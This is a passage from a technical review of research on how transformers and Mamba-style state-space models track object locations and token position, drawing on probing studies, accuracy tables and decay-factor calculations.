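These transformers depend little on an up-to-date record of what each box contains, as their handling of removal shows. Given "Remove the hat from Box 0", they attach a signal to the word "hat" that makes them less likely to name a hat later, whichever box the question is about. When Tang and colleagues erased this signal from CodeLlama's activations at the word for the object, the model named the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect.

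In the original task this shortcut gives the right answer, because each object exists only once. It should fail if the text describes removing a hat from Box 0 while the hat is in Box 3. In that case, CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama in 49%. When two boxes each contained a pill and one pill was removed, the error rates were 56% for CodeLlama and 27% for Llama. When an object was removed and then put into another box, CodeLlama still omitted it 62% of the time, but Llama only 1%.

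*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on symbolic programs used its residual stream as an addressable memory for variables. This memory is still spread across the residual streams of many tokens, which attention can read when the model has to answer a question.

### Why a recurrent model cannot wait for the question

When an SSM reaches "Box 1 contains the", it can't access the earlier sentences directly. Any of the seven boxes could be queried, so its recurrent state has to carry information about all of them. A global probe should therefore do much better on an SSM's recurrent states than Tang and colleagues' probes did on a transformer's residual stream, but nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

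The prediction applies only to the recurrent states. At the last word, the readout may return only the contents of Box 1, so the failure of a global probe on a Mamba's residual stream would be almost no evidence about what the model had stored.

On short texts, an SSM could also put off the work by storing the operations and combining them when the question arrives. Recording one of eight possible places for each of 100 objects takes 300 bits. With 100 objects and seven boxes there are 5,600 possible operations (700 ways to put an object into a box, 700 ways to remove one and 4,200 moves), so each takes about 12.5 bits to record. A list of 24 operations therefore takes about as much space as the full set of locations. On much longer texts, a model with limited memory would do better to keep only the current locations.

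This task also makes it hard to tell whether a model tracks the contents of each box or only records where each object was last mentioned. The last sentence to mention an object normally determines where it is, so a global probe could score very well from a record of last mentions, even if the model never updated its representation of any box. Texts that swap the contents of boxes without naming the objects would make a better test, because a record of last mentions would soon be wrong.

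Tang and colleagues' three awkward cases would also help show, without a probe, how an SSM stores locations. An SSM that stores a separate fact for each combination of object and box should get them right, since removing the hat from Box 0 would leave the fact about Box 3 unchanged. One that stores a single location for each object could easily record the hat's location as "nowhere" and make the same mistake as CodeLlama.

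### What pretrained recurrent models have shown

The closest results on the boxes task come from hybrid models. In *Flash PD-SSM*, Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues (2026) used IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, whose layers are mostly Mamba-2 with some attention layers in between. They froze each model, inserted up to four new recurrent layers before attention layers, and trained only the new layers on texts with up to six changes. They then tested the models on longer texts with up to 26 changes.

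Their own layer, Flash PD-SSM, keeps a small set of transition matrices, and the token determines which one is used. Each matrix can send any entry of the state to any other, so a single layer with N entries can imitate any machine with N states. The table gives percentage accuracy on the longer texts, with one column for each kind of trained part. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to the existing layers.

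| Frozen model | LoRA | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | DeltaNet | Flash PD-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 300M | 38.08 | 53.29 | 54.92 | 49.64 | 53.42 |
| Granite 1B | 54.37 | 72.81 | 76.44 | 68.59 | 74.95 |
| Granite 3B | 56.47 | 85.32 | 85.33 | 84.12 | 90.68 |
| Granite 7B | 48.20 | 87.65 | 77.09 | 88.63 | 89.79 |
| Nemotron 9B | 83.95 | 79.89 | unstable | 82.02 | 89.89 |
| Nemotron 12B | – | 82.04 | unstable | 84.77 | 89.25 |
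| Nemotron 30B | – | 89.14 | 82.34 | 90.45 | 91.77 |

Flash PD-SSM beats Mamba-2 by 0.1 to 10 percentage points in every model. But the other layers don't rank by their ability to track permutations. Mamba-3 can represent more transitions than Mamba-2, yet it scores 10.6 points lower in the 7-billion-parameter Granite and 6.8 points lower in the largest Nemotron. This would make sense if the task consists mainly of resets, which Mamba-2 can already do, because ease of training would then matter more than the extra transitions.

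These scores can't show whether the new layers hold the contents of the boxes. The frozen attention layers still have access to every sentence, so a hybrid could work out the contents only after the question appears, as a transformer does. The new layers might track the boxes, or they might only mark the relevant sentences so that attention can find them more easily. Carzaniga and colleagues measured accuracy and did not probe the activations. Blocking the attention layers' access to the operations while leaving the recurrent states intact would separate the two explanations.

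No one appears to have published results on the boxes task for pretrained models without attention, such as Mamba and RWKV, or to have probed the recurrent state of a pretrained SSM for an object's current location or a variable's current value.

The closest work on names is *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which partially reverse-engineers how a pretrained Mamba completes sentences like "After Anna and Ben arrived, Ben handed the keys to". The correct completion is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. To find it, Mamba has to retain both names and use the repetition to choose between them. It can do this without recording that Ben no longer has the keys.

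## How does a model without positional encodings know where it is in a sequence?

Suppose a text puts a key in Box 0 and later moves it to Box 3. A model can locate the key only if it can distinguish the later statement from the earlier one. Attention alone doesn't record the order of earlier tokens, because it takes a weighted sum of their vectors, and a sum doesn't depend on order. Developers of transformers therefore usually add a *positional encoding*, an explicit signal of each token's position. Some models add a separate vector for each position to the token embeddings. Others use the rotary embeddings (RoPE) described earlier.

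Mamba has no positional encoding. It reads tokens in order, so early and late facts can affect its recurrent state differently, but it isn't obvious whether the state also encodes the current token's position, such as 40th or 400th. Most of the relevant probing experiments used transformers without positional encodings.

### Transformers without positional encodings

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained transformers of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no positional encodings. The largest had a perplexity of 13.10 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 13.05 for one with learned position vectors and 12.51 for one with ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens. Encodings mattered far more for models that fill in masked words using attention in both directions, whose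 perplexity was 147 without encodings and about 4 with any of them.

Haviv and colleagues attribute this difference to the causal mask, which lets each token in an ordinary language model attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) credits the discovery to a 2019 paper by Irie and colleagues and illustrates the effect with the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c. In a one-layer model, the last token attends to the same three vectors in both cases, so it can't distinguish the sequences. A second layer can, because after the first layer the vector for "a" contains information only about "a" in the first sequence, but about both "a" and "b" in the second.

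Haviv and colleagues tested whether their models represented absolute position by training a small nonlinear probe on each layer's output in the residual stream. The probe had to identify a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. It did no better than chance at the first layer, but it could recover position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as it was on the model with learned position vectors. Accuracy fell in the final layers and was lower for tokens late in the sequence.

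Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, which raised the model's average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses its positional information. But shuffling also breaks up phrases, so the experiment shows that the model relies on word order, not that it uses the absolute positions the probe found.

### Position in an untrained network

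Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, froze an untrained, randomly initialised transformer and gave it random vectors instead of text. A nonlinear probe could still estimate each token's position, and it did better when the network had more layers.

At initialisation, attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens it can see, so the output at position m is roughly an average of m random vectors. Averaging more vectors cancels more of their variation. Chi and colleagues show that each coordinate of the attention output has variance

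d²σ⁴ / m

where d is the width of the model and σ is the standard deviation of its initial weights. With their values of 768 and 0.02, the variance is about 0.0094 at the 10th token, 0.00094 at the 100th and 0.00019 at the 500th. It hardly changes from one late token to the next, which may be why Haviv and colleagues' probe was less accurate there. In a fully pretrained model, the lowest layer still followed this pattern closely, but higher layers departed from it.

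In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) identify a different signal. The averages at neighbouring positions point in similar directions because they share almost all their inputs. If the inputs are perpendicular vectors of equal length and attention is perfectly even, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions m and n, where m < n, is √(m/n). It is 0.95 between positions 100 and 110, and 0.5 between positions 100 and 400.

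Zuo and colleagues measured how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens, where chance is 50%. In untrained six-layer transformers the figure was 97% or more after every layer, and in trained ones it was between 76% and 99%. Variance was a less reliable signal after training. At the last layer, the tokens' variances were in the expected order only 43% to 63% of the time on three of the four tasks.

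The probing experiment by Zuo and colleagues is a reason for caution in interpreting Chi and colleagues' result. Zuo and colleagues trained probes on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on the digits 0 to 4. On untrained transformers, a probe given the full activation vector did badly, while one given only the vector's similarity to the last token's vector did well. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence that untrained models contain relative but not absolute position. The full-vector probe may also have done badly because it learned features specific to the five training digits. Chi and colleagues' probe couldn't do that, because its inputs were fresh random vectors.

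If a probe can read position from a network's hidden states, that is weak evidence that the network has learned to track position. A fair baseline for a trained Mamba is therefore an untrained one, with different tokens in the probe's training and test sequences.

### A decaying state as a clock

A recurrent state can indicate position for an even simpler reason. Suppose one channel multiplies its state by a decay factor a at every token and then adds the same amount b. Starting from zero, the state follows the formula from the parity example:

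h_t = b (1 − a^t) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.99 and b = 1, the state is about 9.6 at token 10, 63.4 at token 100 and 99.996 at token 1,000. It keeps rising, but the next token adds only b × a^t, which is 0.90 after token 10, 0.37 after token 100 and 0.00004 after token 1,000. Because these increments shrink, the channel hardly separates late positions, though it separates early ones well.

Channels with different decay factors cover different ranges of positions. In the table, the first number is the percentage of its final value a channel has reached, and the second is how many percentage points the next token adds.

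| Decay factor | Token 10 | Token 100 | Token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65.1 / 3.5 | 99.997 / 0.0003 | 100 / 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 / 0.90 | 63.4 / 0.37 | 99.996 / 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 / 0.10 | 9.5 / 0.09 | 63.2 / 0.04 |

The decay factor that best separates token t from token t + 1 is t / (t + 1), or about 0.99 at token 100 and 0.999 at token 1,000. Even with that factor, the next token moves the channel by only about 1/(2.7t) of its range. Late positions should therefore be harder to read from a recurrent state as well, even if its channels have decay factors suited to every range of positions.

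Real inputs vary, though. A channel's average input produces the position signal, and variation around that average adds noise. If the input varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation as large as its average, and a = 0.99, the noise corresponds to an error of about 3 tokens at token 10, 18 tokens at token 100, and well over 100 tokens at token 300. A probe can reduce the noise by combining many channels, but this helps less the more similarly the channels respond to the same words.

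Some evidence suggests that a trained Mamba's recurrent state has a large component that doesn't depend on the text, as this clock requires. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) ran sentences through a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters and took the final recurrent state, averaged over the N numbers in each channel. These averaged states had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 between unrelated sentences. They suggest that the model writes in nearly the same direction whatever the text.

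This doesn't show that the shared component encodes position. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, which would change as a clock rises, and Wagh and Singh didn't test for position. Their explanation also describes what happens after 128 tokens, the maximum length in most of their experiments, but two of their example sentences have only five or six words. If they padded short sentences to the maximum length, the identical padding could have made the final states similar.

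### When the clock depends on the text

In Mamba, the decay factor exp(Δ_t A) varies with the token. For a value that Mamba stores at the start of a text, the decay factors up to token t combine into

exp(A (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_t))

The exponent depends on the sum of the step sizes, not on the number of tokens. With A = −0.1, ten tokens with a step size of 1 leave 37% of the stored value, and so do a hundred tokens with a step size of 0.1. A probe reading only this entry couldn't distinguish ten important words from a hundred filler words.

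*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) notes that a very large step size nearly erases the state. A channel that tracks position therefore starts again from that token. In a model that reads chess notation character by character, a channel that resets at every space would measure how far the current character is into its move. A trained Mamba may therefore represent the distance from the last space, line break or full stop more accurately than the distance from the start of the text. It could also track the distance from the start if training makes the step size in some channels nearly the same for every token.

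As with the parity task, a position signal that only rises and levels off cannot distinguish odd from even positions in sequences of unlimited length, but it could still indicate whose turn it is in a 60-move Othello game.

### Distance between tokens

Finding the latest statement about the key requires knowing which statement is nearer, but not its exact position. A decaying state provides this information even after its absolute clock has levelled off. Suppose again that a channel has a constant decay factor a and independent inputs. Its state k tokens later is a^k times the current state plus a contribution from the new inputs, which is unrelated to the current state. Once the state's variance has settled, the correlation between the two states is a^k.

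For a = 0.9, this correlation is 0.90 at a distance of one token, 0.35 at ten and 0.00003 at a hundred. These values are the same near token 100 and near token 10,000. In Zuo and colleagues' idealised transformer, by contrast, the similarity between vectors ten tokens apart rises from 0.95 near token 100 to 0.9995 near token 10,000. Attention could therefore use recurrent channels to favour nearby tokens anywhere in a long text, if the vectors it compares contain those channels' readouts.

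*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) proposes that in hybrid models, layers that blend each token with its recent neighbours supply relative position to later attention layers that have no positional encoding ("NoPE"). The paper tests this in models that use either attention over a short window or Kimi Delta Attention, a linear recurrent layer related to DeltaNet, so its evidence is about close relatives of Mamba rather than Mamba itself.

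### Hybrid models that drop the encodings

In 2024, Lieber and colleagues trained two versions of their Jamba hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, one with no positional encoding and the other with RoPE in its attention layers. The two versions had the same average log-probability per byte, to three decimal places, on web text, books and code. Benchmark results were mixed. RoPE raised the score on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, from 64.2 to 65.5, but lowered the score on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about long stories, from 50.5 to 46.2.

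Lieber and colleagues write that Jamba's Mamba layers "presumably" provide the positional information. Comparing Jamba with and without RoPE can't establish this, because Haviv and colleagues' transformers, which had no Mamba layers, also did almost as well without positional encodings. Jamba's attention layers could get positional information from their causal mask. A pure transformer trained on the same data with and without RoPE would have been a useful control.

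The small difference between the two Jambas suggests that the Mamba layers help. Their log-probabilities differed by at most about 0.001 per byte. In Haviv and colleagues' largest model, leaving out ALiBi lowered log-probability by about 0.046 per token, or roughly 0.01 per byte if a token averages four bytes. The comparison is rough because the encodings, data and architectures all differ.

Later hybrids have also moved away from positional encodings. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, developers first used RoPE in the global attention layers, then applied it to only part of each vector, and most recently dropped it. One reason to drop it is that RoPE models tend to deteriorate quickly on texts longer than those they trained on. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) reports that removing the encodings from full-attention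 layers improves performance on long texts, including texts beyond the training length. This held for hybrids with short-window attention and for hybrids with linear attention, the family that includes Kimi Delta Attention.

Luo (2026) studied the decay factors that *ZetaGPT* learns. The model uses no positional encoding and puts a small diagonal SSM before the attention in every block. Luo tracked the SSMs of the 34-million-parameter version over the first fifth of pretraining and expressed each decay factor a as a memory horizon, −1 / ln(a), which is the number of tokens after which 37% of a stored value remains.

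The median horizon fell from 7.9 tokens to 5.7. A clock with a horizon of 5.7 tokens reaches 99% of its final value after about 26 tokens, but the model's training sequences were 256 tokens long. The typical channel could therefore indicate the distance between nearby tokens but not absolute position over most of the sequence. Some channels developed decay factors above 0.99, which correspond to horizons of about 100 tokens or more. The standard deviation of the decay factors across tokens also rose from 0.037 to 0.094, so any clock became more dependent on the text.

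Luo interprets these changes as the mechanism by which the model represents position. The measurements don't establish this, since a model also needs a range of memory lengths to store content. Luo neither probed the activations for position nor trained a version with RoPE for comparison. The SSM module also contains a short convolution, which can distinguish the order of neighbouring tokens without recurrent state.

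A video model offers a different kind of test, because training can decide how much explicit position to add. Rawat, Sardari and Mustafa (2026), in *PAM-Mamba*, use Mamba layers to detect overlapping actions in video. Before the first layer, the model computes

x' = x + tanh(g) P

where x is the sequence of video features, P is a learned table with one vector per position, and g is a single learned number. Training starts with g = 0, so the model initially receives no explicit positional signal.

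Removing the table and its gate raised average precision by 0.46 points on Charades, a dataset of short videos, and lowered it by 0.75 on MultiTHUMOS, which has longer ones. Rawat and colleagues conclude that explicit position matters most for long sequences, but the 0.75-point drop could easily be noise. Precision on MultiTHUMOS fell by 0.87 points when they switched off a training technique that has no effect at the batch size they used, and they attribute that drop to variation between runs.

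The set-up also makes absolute position less useful. The model is trained on randomly chosen clips of up to 256 features, so the 50th feature of a clip can come from almost anywhere in a long video. The model also scans each clip forwards and backwards, so its recurrent states could encode a feature's distance from either end.

### Has anyone probed Mamba for position?

No published study appears to have probed Mamba's recurrent state or residual stream for absolute position, in either trained or untrained models. The nearest evidence comes from *Retrievit* (2026), which compares transformers, SSMs and hybrids on retrieval tasks. It examines the embeddings of "position tokens", which represent places in the sequence. In models with SSM layers, training on next-token prediction arranged these embeddings in order, so that neighbouring positions had similar vectors. Transformers did not develop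 this structure, even without positional encodings.

*Retrievit* attributes the difference to Mamba's update rule, which builds each state from the previous state and the current input. The result suggests that SSMs readily learn that position 7 is next to position 8. But an ordered set of embeddings for position tokens doesn't show that the recurrent state contains the position of an arbitrary word.

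An untrained Mamba would be a good place to start, because the recurrence makes a specific prediction. If the writes to a channel are random and average zero, the state has no rising average to act as a clock. Its typical size still grows. With independent writes of variance s² and a constant decay factor a, the state's variance after t tokens is

s² (1 − a^(2t)) / (1 − a²)

For a = 0.99 and s = 1, this is about 9 at token 10, 44 at token 100 and 50 from around token 300. The variance rises and then levels off, whereas in Chi and colleagues' transformers it falls with position. A nonlinear probe could estimate early positions from the size of the state, but a linear probe couldn't, because positive and negative values are equally likely at every position. A linear probe that succeeded only after training would therefore be better evidence of a learned clock than a nonlinear probe that succeeded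 on a trained model, with no untrained model for comparison.

The probing method in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) would help separate a token clock from a count of events. The paper gives transformers a list of 20 sentences of the form "the cup is in Box C" and trains a linear probe on the residual stream at each box letter to predict the sentence's place in the list. A second probe predicts the object, which is assigned at random so that it carries no information about position. In a Mamba, the list-position probe could succeed even if the model tracked only tokens, because every sentence has about the same length. If the sentences varied in length and the probe still identified the seventh one whether it began at token 50 or token 150, the model would be tracking the number of statements rather than tokens.
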